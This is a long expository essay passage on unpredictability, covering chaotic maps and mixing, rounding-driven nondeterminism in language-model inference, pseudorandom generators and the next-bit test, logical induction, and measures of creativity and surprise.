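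Another reader defended Heninger, arguing that the precision of the available information limits how useful intelligence can be. This is true when nobody can intervene between the launch and the result. For example, extra intelligence can't make up for missing precision if the task is to launch a ball so that it makes exactly thirty collisions among the disks. But the missing precision doesn't limit the score in a game with flippers, because they let the player start again from a known position. Heninger's calculation therefore gives a limit only for a forecaster who can't intervene.

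### What is new about chaotic unpredictability

Errors also grow in some systems that nobody calls chaotic. If we double x at every step and never subtract 1, any error doubles too, but so does x, so an error of 0.1% stays at 0.1%. Werndl therefore asks what kind of unpredictability chaotic systems have that other deterministic systems lack, and rejects several common answers, including exponential growth of errors.

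Werndl also rejects an answer from the philosopher Peter Smith, who pointed to a combination of large-scale order and unpredictable detail. Some chaotic systems settle into a small region of possible states, called an attractor, and then move unpredictably inside it. A forecaster can know that such a system will stay in its attractor without knowing which state it will be in. Werndl replies that many chaotic systems have no attractor, and that some systems with attractors have this combination without being chaotic.

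Her own answer depends on a property called mixing, in which any group of starting states eventually spreads evenly through all the possible states, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. In symbols,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mu\bigl(T^{-n}(B)\cap A\bigr)=\mu(A)\,\mu(B)$$

Here μ gives the probability that the system's state is in a given set. A is the set of possible starting states, and T^{-n}(B) is the set of states from which the system will be in B after n steps. Dividing the left side by μ(A) gives the probability that a system that started in A is in B after n steps. As n grows, this probability approaches μ(B), the probability for someone who knows nothing about the start.

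For the doubling map, suppose we know that x started between 0.300 and 0.301, with every value in that range equally likely, and want to know whether x is below 1/2 after each step. Through step 6 we can answer with certainty. The probability that x is below 1/2 is 78% at step 7, 22% at steps 8 and 9, and 51% at step 10. From then on it stays within 1.2 percentage points of the 50% we would have given without any measurement.

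Werndl concludes that the new feature of chaos is that all events far enough in the past are approximately irrelevant for predicting any given event. By contrast, someone who once saw the position of an accurate clock's minute hand, to within a minute, can use that information to predict the hand's position at any later time.

Werndl's conclusion follows almost immediately from defining chaos as mixing, so she spends most of her argument defending that definition. She goes through the main systems that mathematicians agree are chaotic, including certain billiard tables and Lorenz's equations, and finds that they are mixing, while systems that everyone considers regular are not. For some of the chaotic systems, the evidence for mixing is only numerical. Her definition differs from the usual one because a mixing system need not have a positive Lyapunov exponent.

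Her result does not establish how soon the past becomes irrelevant. "Sufficiently past" might mean ten steps or a billion years. To find out whether a forecast for next week is possible, one still has to calculate how errors grow from the present state.

Mixing can leave long-run averages predictable, because information about the start disappears and almost every start leads to the same average. In the doubling map, x spends half its time below 1/2 for almost every starting value. One exception is 1/7, which leads to 2/7, 4/7 and then back to 1/7, so x spends two thirds of its time below 1/2. A starting value picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

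A chaotic system need not spend equal time in every part of its range. In the logistic map, for almost every starting value, x spends about 41% of its time below 0.1 or above 0.9, although these two ranges make up only a fifth of the interval. An observer who cannot predict x a hundred steps ahead can still accurately predict this percentage over the next million steps. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a certain day next year can say roughly how many rainy days to expect, as long as the climate does not change much.

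### Chaos on a digital computer

The results about mixing concern numbers with infinitely many digits, but a computer's memory can hold only finitely many different values. An exact copy of that memory has no initial error to grow, so chaos does not prevent anyone from predicting a program by running a copy. If Lorenz had typed in all six decimal places and kept everything else the same, his second run would have repeated the first.

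Finite memory also changes what a chaotic rule does. The usual computer format for fractions keeps 53 significant binary digits. Suppose the doubling map starts from a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, such as a value from Python's standard random-number function. Each doubling shifts the digits left without rounding, but no new digits come in on the right, so x reaches 0 after at most 53 steps and stays there.

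The same happens from other starting values, although it may take slightly longer. With exact arithmetic, the sequence from 0.3 goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.6, so it never reaches 0. But 0.3 has infinitely many binary digits, so the computer stores the nearest available fraction, which is too small by about 10⁻¹⁷. The map doubles this error at every step, and after 54 steps the program gives 0 instead of the correct value, 0.2.

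The logistic map does not stop at 0 so quickly, but most of its steps involve rounding. One program might compute its rule as 4x(1 − x) and another as 4x − 4x². These are algebraically equal, but the computer rounds their intermediate results differently, and after about 50 steps the two programs usually give completely different values. Each program gives the same results every time it runs, but neither can predict the exact logistic map that far ahead.

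### Language models with sampling switched off

Differences in rounding can also change the text a language model produces. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Users can switch off this random choice, called sampling, by setting a number called the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same question often produces different answers on different runs.

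Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it begins with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it begins with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

According to a common explanation, the order varies because a graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores and adds their results in whichever order they finish. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this is not the main cause. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The calculations a language model uses to produce text typically contain no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

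According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is that servers process requests from several users together in batches. Batch size affects how the processor divides up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests. But each user sees only her own request, and the number of other people using the server at that moment can change her answer.

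To measure the effect, the laboratory gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba, with the temperature at 0. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The model uses everything it has already written to choose the next token, so a single different word can change the rest of the text.

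Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Without this change, a processor might divide 1,000 entries into four groups of 250 at one time and two groups of 500 at another, depending on how busy it is. The new kernels always use the same group size. If that size is 256, they divide the entries into three groups of 256 and one of the remaining 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

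The remedy takes extra time. In a separate test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how developers built on this work in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

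*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs, like the batch size, can change the rounding and so affect a model's answers. The problem is especially serious for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A small rounding difference near the beginning can lead to a different chain of thought and even change the model's accuracy on a test.

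Research in 2026 has concentrated on making deterministic operation faster. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a matrix kernel of the new kind at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% slower than the standard one at 527 trillion. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a loss of only about 20% for its own matrix kernel. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use deterministic operation mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (August 2026) keeps the ordinary fast kernels, provided that a request's position in the batch does not affect its result. It pads the batches so that the server controls the shapes of the calculations. In tests on three large models, the output stayed deterministic, and *CoRun* produced 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the method with special kernels.

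*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that the variability of language models' answers is valuable and that running the models deterministically suppresses it. But a server that fixes the order of the additions could still choose tokens at random, using a different seed for each answer and storing the seed so that somebody can repeat the answer later.

"Chaos" describes the differences between these texts only loosely. As in a chaotic system, a tiny difference can have large effects, but the difference in the text did not grow gradually. The texts were identical for 102 tokens and then diverged at one word. A rounding error in the sixth decimal place has no effect on the choice if the best token scores 20 and the next best 17. If the two scores are almost equal, the same error can reverse their order, and the model continues from a different sentence. Thinking Machines Lab counted different texts,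 which does not show whether small errors grow exponentially, so the count cannot establish a positive Lyapunov exponent.

The text depends sensitively on an input the user cannot see. Someone could reproduce each of the 80 texts exactly with the same hardware and software and a record of how the server grouped and processed all the requests.

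## Pseudorandomness: output that a limited observer cannot predict

A language model's user may fail to predict its exact words because she cannot see the other requests in the batch. In 1950 Turing described a case in which the observer sees every input and output and lacks only the program. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

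Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because their behaviour follows no complete set of laws. He replied that nobody could be sure of having searched enough for such laws. If observation always revealed them, an observer should be able to learn enough within, say, a thousand years to predict what a machine will do, and he thought that no observer could do this for his program.

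Collecting the replies to all 10^16 sixteen-figure inputs would take more than 600 million years at two seconds each. In a thousand years the observer could try about one in 630,000 of the inputs, so she has to infer the program from a small sample.

But a small sample contains enough information. If a unit of storage is one bit, there are at most 2^1,000 possible programs. The observer tries 70,000 numbers chosen at random, which takes less than two days, and rules out every program that would have given a different reply to any of them. The chance that even one of the remaining programs disagrees with Turing's on more than 1% of inputs is below one in 10,000, so she can pick any of them and expect it to be right on at least 99% of inputs. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because she can rule out any program that fails to reply within the two-second limit.

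No computer could check 2^1,000 programs, a number with 302 digits. *Unpredictable* (2001), a university web page about random number generators, applies the same reasoning to any generator whose program has a known maximum length. Such a generator can therefore be unpredictable only to observers with limited resources.

### When a single sequence is random

Every series of 20 fair coin tosses has the same chance, about one in a million. Yet Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998), in *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness*, observe that people readily accept 01111011001101110001 as a result and are astonished by twenty 0s. They suggest this is because we believe the first string has only complicated descriptions, while the second has a simple one.

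In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others turned this idea into a definition. A string is random if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is close to the string's own length. Most strings are random in this sense because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has such a program.

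"Close to" leaves the boundary vague, and Muchnik and colleagues accept that randomness in finite strings is a matter of degree. For infinite sequences, Per Martin-Löf gave a sharp definition in 1966, based on tests with levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level m, a program lists beginnings that count as suspicious, and these may cover at most a fraction 2^−m of all sequences. A sequence fails the test if it has a suspicious beginning at every level. For example, the test for "every second digit is 0" can list at level m all beginnings that have 0 in the first m of those places. A sequence is random if it passes every such test. Mathematicians later proved that these are exactly the sequences whose beginnings nobody can compress by more than some fixed number of bits, if complexity is measured using programs none of which is the beginning of another.

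Muchnik and colleagues show that a random sequence cannot be defined as one that obeys no law at all. Coin tosses obey the law of large numbers, so the proportion of 1s approaches one half. Someone who knows this can rule out some continuations of any long enough beginning, such as those that bring the proportion of 1s below 40%. A sequence that obeys no law of this kind would therefore violate the law of large numbers, and no one would believe that it came from a fair coin.

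### Betting against a sequence

Muchnik and colleagues define predictability with a betting game. A player called Man starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the digits of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. At each move he chooses any digit he has not yet seen, wherever it is in the sequence, predicts its value, and stakes any part of his capital. He wins an amount equal to his stake if he is right and loses the stake if he is wrong. He wins the game if his capital grows beyond every limit. The sequence is predictable if some computable strategy wins against it.

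Suppose 60% of the digits are 1s. Man can stake a tenth of his capital on 1 every time. After 1,000 digits, with 600 wins and 400 losses, his capital is

$$1.1^{600}\times0.9^{400}\approx3.4\text{ million}.$$

The strategy still works if the surplus of 1s appears only in a subsequence, provided a program can select each digit before Man sees it. For example, the alternating sequence 010101... has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but Man can win by betting only on every second digit, which is always 1.

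Counting frequencies does not detect every sequence that Man can beat. Suppose a coin's chance of landing 1 on toss n is 1/2 + 1/(4√n), which is 52.5% on toss 100 and 50.25% on toss 10,000. Because the bias shrinks toward zero, the proportion of 1s still approaches one half, both in the whole sequence and in any subsequence that a program selects in advance. Yet the bias shrinks slowly enough that a player who knows the formula can make unlimited profits from almost every sequence the coin produces. Muchnik and colleagues use coins of this kind to prove that their definition is stricter than one that considers only frequencies. They also show that every sequence with incompressible beginnings is unpredictable in the betting game, but in 1998 they left open whether the converse holds.

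The output of a short program fails all these definitions. If a 1,000-bit program prints a million digits, anyone can compress the digits to about 1,000 bits by storing the program. Someone who has the program can win every bet by running it. Even without knowing which program it is, Man can divide his capital equally among all 2^1,000 candidates and let each share bet everything on that candidate's next digit. (Opposite bets on the same digit cancel out.) The share that follows the right program doubles a million times, from 2^−1,000 to 2^999,000. Muchnik and colleagues prove more generally that if Man knows a finite sequence belongs to a set containing a fraction q of all sequences of that length, he can multiply his capital by 1/q, and no strategy guarantees him more.

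The same applies to the digits of π, which a short program can compute. By these definitions they are not random, though they pass the usual statistical tests.

### The next-bit test

In Muchnik and colleagues' game, the strategy must be computable but may take as long as it likes. Cryptographers limit the time as well. They study generators that take a secret seed of k random bits and deterministically stretch it into a longer output. In the early 1980s Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed what people now call the next-bit test. A predictor A receives the first i bits of the output and must name the next one. The generator passes if, for every efficient predictor and every position i,

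$$\Pr\bigl[A(x_1,\dots,x_i)=x_{i+1}\bigr]\le\frac12+\varepsilon(k).$$

The probability is taken over all possible seeds. "Efficient" means that the predictor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The advantage ε(k) must eventually fall below 1/k, 1/k², and every other fixed power of 1/k, so that lengthening the seed soon makes the advantage useless.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator that passes the next-bit test also passes every other efficient test for telling its output from truly random bits. Passing this seemingly narrow test therefore rules out other flaws too, such as too many long runs of 1s or a pattern visible only when one reads the output backwards.

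The proof turns any successful test into a predictor. Suppose the output has 1,000 bits, and a test outputs "generator" 10 percentage points more often for generated strings than for random ones. The proof uses a series of strings. The first is completely random, the second has one generated bit followed by 999 random ones, the third has two generated bits, and so on until the whole string comes from the generator. The rate of "generator" outputs rises by 10 points over 1,000 steps, so at some step it rises by at least 0.01 points. Suppose this happens when bit 301 changes from random to generated.

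To predict bit 301, a predictor takes the 300 generated bits before it, adds a random guess for bit 301, fills the rest of the string with random bits, and runs the test. If the result is "generator", the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it flips it. This prediction is right at least 50.01% of the time. The advantage is tiny after dividing by the length of the output, but it is still large enough that the generator fails the next-bit test. The reverse direction is easier, because anyone who can predict a bit can test a string by checking whether the prediction is correct.

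Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that when an input is chosen at random, every efficient method almost always fails to find any input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product. A pseudorandom generator that stretches its seed is itself a one-way function from seeds to outputs. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved the harder direction, that one can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

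*Unpredictable* links the security of such generators to the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equaled NP, one-way functions could not exist. But a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case. That would not be enough to prove any generator secure, because a generator needs a problem that is hard for almost every random seed.

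Turing's program replies to inputs instead of printing a stream of bits. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined pseudorandom functions, which meet a version of his challenge. Even an observer who chooses inputs and sees the replies cannot efficiently tell the replies to new inputs from random numbers. They showed how to make such a function from any generator that passes the next-bit test and doubles the length of its seed. One writes the input in binary and runs the generator on a secret key. One keeps the left half of the result if the first binary digit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then uses that half as the seed for the next digit. A sixteen-figure number has at most 54 binary digits, so a reply takes at most 54 runs of the generator. Programs like the one Turing described therefore exist if one-way functions do, although his own program may have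 been much easier to predict than he thought.

### A generator that three outputs expose

The program that printed L and H used a rule of a very common type, the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the current number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, it produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

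and then returns to 1. Every number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once, so a test that only counts how often each number occurs finds nothing wrong.

Suppose an observer knows that the modulus is 16 but does not know a or c. She sees 1, 8 and 11. Writing ≡ for "leaves the same remainder after division by 16", she has two equations:

$$a+c\equiv8,\qquad 8a+c\equiv11.$$

Subtracting the first from the second removes c and gives 7a ≡ 3. Ordinary division does not work with remainders, but 7 × 7 = 49, which leaves a remainder of 1, so multiplying both sides by 7 isolates a:

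$$a\equiv7\times3=21\equiv5,\qquad c\equiv8-5=3.$$

She can now calculate 5 × 11 + 3 = 58. Dividing by 16 leaves 10, the next number in the list, and she can predict every later number the same way. The method works anywhere in this sequence because the difference between neighbouring outputs, 4x + 3 modulo 16, is always odd, and multiplication by an odd number is reversible modulo 16. With other constants the difference may be even, and she may need more outputs.

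If she doesn't know the modulus m either, she can find it from a fourth output. The differences between neighbouring outputs are 7, 3 and −1. Each difference is the one before times a, apart from multiples of m, so the first times the third must differ from the square of the second by a multiple of m. Here 7 × (−1) − 3² = −16, so m must divide 16. It must also be larger than 11, because 11 appears as a remainder. The modulus is therefore 16.

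Larger numbers make the sequence only slightly harder to predict. With a modulus of 2^64, the sequence can be far too long to print, but a computer can still do the same algebra in a fraction of a second. The last binary digit is even easier to predict. Odd and even numbers alternate in the list above, so an observer can predict that digit perfectly without using algebra.

### A generator that relies on a hard problem

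Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a very different generator in 1986. It uses the repeated squaring of time-lock puzzles, but outputs only the last binary digit of each remainder. The modulus N is the product of two secret primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. With N = 23 × 47 = 1,081, as before, and a starting value of 3, the hidden numbers are

9, 81, 75, 220, 836, 570, 600, 27, 729, 670,

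and the output is 1110000110.

If the generator published the hidden numbers, anyone who knew N could square the latest one and get the next. An observer who sees only the final digits cannot do this. Mathematicians have proved that any efficient method of guessing the next digit noticeably more than half the time would yield an efficient method of factoring N. Despite centuries of work on factoring, no one has found an efficient method for products with hundreds of digits.

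This generator is slow because it must multiply huge numbers to produce each bit. Most computers use fast generators built from ciphers, which scramble a secret key and a counter in many rounds. No one has proved that breaking these fast generators is as hard as a well-known problem such as factoring, so people trust them mainly because years of attempts to break them have failed. Both kinds need a seed that nobody can guess, and attackers have broken real systems that lacked one.

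### Probabilities for facts that are already fixed

An observer who cannot predict a digit may still need to give it a probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a known program will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that we have not seen, or the program may compute something that we have not worked out, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. We need to look at the coin to remove the first kind of uncertainty, but we can remove the second just by thinking or calculating.

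Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", because anything implies a mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

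Most people would say 10%, and the Brier score shows why this is sensible. A forecaster who gives each of the ten possible digits 10% always scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. One who is certain of a 7 every time scores 0 when she is right and 2 when she is wrong. If 7 turns up a tenth of the time over many distant digits, she averages 1.8, which is twice as bad. Although each digit is fixed, the forecaster has no time to compute them, so she needs a policy for a large number of digits.

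### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues based their general standard for such probabilities on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a probability of 10% means she will buy or sell a share for 10 cents. New proofs arrive every day. On day n, for example, the reasoner might receive every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

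The traders are programs that use the prices to decide what to buy and sell. On day n, a trader's computing time may not exceed some fixed power of n. A trader's possible gains and losses are those it would have under any valuation of its shares that the proofs so far allow. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restates this as roughly the condition that no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits.

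Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. Each later share costs 50 cents and is immediately worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must prevent this, so it must eventually raise the price towards $1.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists. To construct one, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders, give them limited budgets, and combine them into a single trader, with less and less weight on later ones. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Its total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1, so no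 efficient trader can exploit the market.

Such prices exist only because the rules forbid traders to react abruptly. A statement that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents resembles the box that lights the opposite lamp from the one predicted. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, it would trade at every price. But a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

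### What the theorem says about digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns the right frequency for statements that look random to it. The statements must be easy to write down, and each must be provable or refutable. They count as pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them is true in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient algorithm can pick out, even with access to the inductor's prices. The inductor's price for statement n on day n then approaches p as n grows.

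The proof again uses a trader. Suppose the true frequency is 10%, but the price keeps falling to 8 cents. The trader can buy whenever this happens and wait for the result before risking much more. Every thousand shares cost $80 and pay out about $100, so the trader's profits grow without limit, which the definition forbids.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit of π in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. In its usual version Ack(3, 3) is 61, but nobody could write out Ack(4, 4). The nth digit would not work, because a program can compute it in a time that grows no faster than a power of n, so a trader would have time to find it on day n and exploit a price of 10 cents. If no efficient method can predict the digits in positions Ack(n, n), the price of "digit Ack(n, n) is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. It moves to 0 or $1 only when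 the market has had time to determine the digit. The absence of an efficient method is an assumption, since even the frequencies of the digits of π remain unproven.

A logical inductor can also learn facts about a program's outputs long before anyone could compute them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. After enough days, the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1, even if computing that output would take until a vastly later day. The prices of the three outputs add up to nearly $1. If the outputs are pseudorandom and equally frequent, each price approaches 33 cents.

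Good probabilities can look badly calibrated for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of statements that distant digits of π are even. The first statement is about one digit, the next ten are all about a second digit, the next hundred are about a third, and so on. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give every statement 50%. But the last 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are either all true or all false, so at least 90% or at most 10% of the statements she gave 50% will be true. If the digits are hard to predict, a stronger version of their theorem still gives 50% in this case.

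### Practical limits and later work

All these results concern the long run. If every price on day 23 were changed to 0, the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days cannot give a trader unlimited profits. So the theorems guarantee nothing about the probability of one particular digit today. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can take any theorem and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such an algorithm could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is as hard as the halting problem.

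The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it searches through possible prices by brute force, and it cannot choose which questions deserve more computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's prediction method, which is uncomputable but has helped people design practical methods.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from probabilities to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent repeatedly chooses between options, keeps testing every efficient hypothesis about which choice pays best, and follows the hypotheses that earn the rewards they predict. Oesterheld and his colleagues prove that the agent learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payout. Given a choice between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 when a distant digit is a 7,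 it learns to take the ticket, provided the digits are pseudorandom to it.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, also applies Yao's idea of an efficient test to ordinary forecasts. It considers programs that give each person a probability of some event, such as a disease. The probabilities are acceptable if no test from a chosen class can distinguish the actual outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with those probabilities. A forecast of 30% for one patient can pass even if her illness is already certain, as long as the tests cannot detect what makes it certain.

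## Creativity: surprising results that are also valuable

The output of a good pseudorandom generator is unpredictable to anyone without the seed, but that does not make it creative. People who ask whether a computer can be creative want to know whether it can produce something both unexpected and valuable. The question predates electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

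Lovelace's claim allows for results that people do not know in advance. In the same notes, she hoped the engine would calculate values too laborious to work out by hand, and she remarked that someone could invent a formula arbitrarily and use the engine to obtain numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of. But the engine would get these results only by following methods people had given it.

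### Turing's reply

In 1950, Turing responded to a variant of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He preferred this variant because he could refute it from experience. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result.

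This refutes the variant but shows little about the machine. Someone who hastily calculates 17 × 24 as 398 will be surprised when a pocket calculator displays 408, but a more careful person won't be. Turing expected critics to reply that such surprises came from his own creative mental act. He answered that people need the same mental act to be surprised by a person or a book. That is true, but it means we cannot tell from surprise alone whether its source is creative. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that a rainbow can surprise us without originating anything, while a friend's original theorem may not surprise us at all.

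Turing's better argument is that people who learn a fact don't immediately know everything that follows from it, which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to overlook. A machine that only works out consequences can therefore tell us something new. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules perfectly still don't know the answer.

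In a 1951 BBC broadcast, which Delacroix quotes, Turing set a higher standard. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if it did "something interesting which we had not anticipated". A surprise that comes from a wrong guess about a voltage does not meet this standard, because it is not interesting.

### Boden's definition

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new in history or new only to the person who has it. A girl who compares sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* is being creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, each with its own kind of surprise.

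| Kind | What happens | Why it surprises | Boden's computer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Familiar ideas come together in an unfamiliar way | The combination is improbable | JAPE, which makes punning jokes |
| Exploratory | Someone finds a new possibility within an existing style | Nobody had noticed that the style allowed it | AARON, which makes line drawings |
| Transformational | Someone changes the rules of the style | The idea had seemed impossible | Programs that change their own rules to breed new images |

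Whether a program counts as exploring or transforming depends partly on how one describes it. A program that changes its drawing rules does so by following other rules, which stay fixed. A viewer who knows only the old drawings sees a transformation, while the programmer may see a result that her program always allowed.

Noise can easily be new and, in one sense, surprising. A program that prints 40 random letters has more than 10^56 equally likely outputs, so its text is almost certainly new, and nobody could have predicted it. A chaotic rule can also produce a sequence that no one has seen or could have forecast from a rough measurement. The random letters might make a good password, but they have no value as a poem. Boden compares random combination to shaking marbles in a bag. A combination has value only if people can find some intelligible link between its parts.

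### Bayesian surprise

There are two common ways to put a number on surprise. Shannon surprise measures how improbable an event was. If its probability was p, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. Bayesian surprise, a measure developed by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, instead compares an observer's beliefs before and after the event:

$$S=\sum_h P(h\mid d)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid d)}{P(h)}$$

Here h stands for each hypothesis the observer considers, P(h) is its probability before she sees the data d, and P(h | d) is its probability afterward. If her beliefs do not change, the surprise is zero.

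Suppose an observer is 99.9% sure that a program imitates fair coin tosses, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is broken and prints only 0s. She then sees 20 digits.

| Digits | Shannon surprise | Probability afterwards that the program is broken | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01111011001101110001 | 20.0 bits | 0 | 0.001 bits |
| 00000000000000000000 | 10.0 bits | 99.9% | 9.9 bits |

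The twenty 0s changed her mind about the program, while she learned almost nothing from the mixed digits, even though they were much less probable. This helps explain why people are astonished when a fair coin produces twenty 0s. It also means that noise from a source already known to be random has high Shannon surprise but no Bayesian surprise.

An observer who had been completely certain that the program worked would have had no Bayesian surprise at the twenty 0s either, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Delacroix explains that a learning program that is almost certain of its model can stop learning when its surroundings change, so engineers preserve some uncertainty.

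Bayesian surprise still ignores value, since a broken generator is surprising and useless. In 2019 Tsao, Ting and Johnson, three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, proposed multiplying an idea's usefulness u by the amount l that people learn from trying it. If beliefs about the usefulness follow bell curves before and after the trial, the measure is

$$c=u\,l,\qquad l=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}-\frac12+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_0^2}+\frac{(m_1-m_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

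where m₀ and m₁ are the expected usefulness before and after, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations, which measure uncertainty. The first three terms of l depend only on how much the uncertainty shrinks. The last depends on how far the result was from what people expected, and it grows with the square of that distance.

Suppose an engineer tests three changes to a slow program and measures the usefulness of each in seconds saved. Her estimate of the time saved has a standard deviation of 2 seconds before each test and 1 second afterwards.

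| Change | Expected saving | Saving found | Learning l | Creative outcome c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| B | −2 | 4 | 4.82 | 19.3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4.82 | 0 |

A and B are equally useful, but B scores about fifteen times as high because she had expected it to make the program slower. She learned as much from C as from B, but C saved no time. B has what Tsao and his colleagues call "implausible utility". Their historical example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades before the evidence showed he was right.

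The score also depends on the judge. If the engineer had been overconfident, with a standard deviation of 1 second before the test, B would have scored 72. Turing's hurried calculations cause the same problem, because a poor forecaster finds more things surprising. A fair comparison between ideas therefore needs a well-informed judge with calibrated expectations.

### The Lovelace Test

*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) argues that Turing's imitation game encourages programmers to build systems that merely trick people. It proposes the Lovelace Test, in which an artificial agent's designers are the judges. To pass, the agent must produce something that its designers cannot explain, even using everything they know about how they built it. The agent must also be able to repeat the process, so a lucky hardware fault doesn't count.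 R&D World describes the test as requiring the item to be valuable, novel and surprising.

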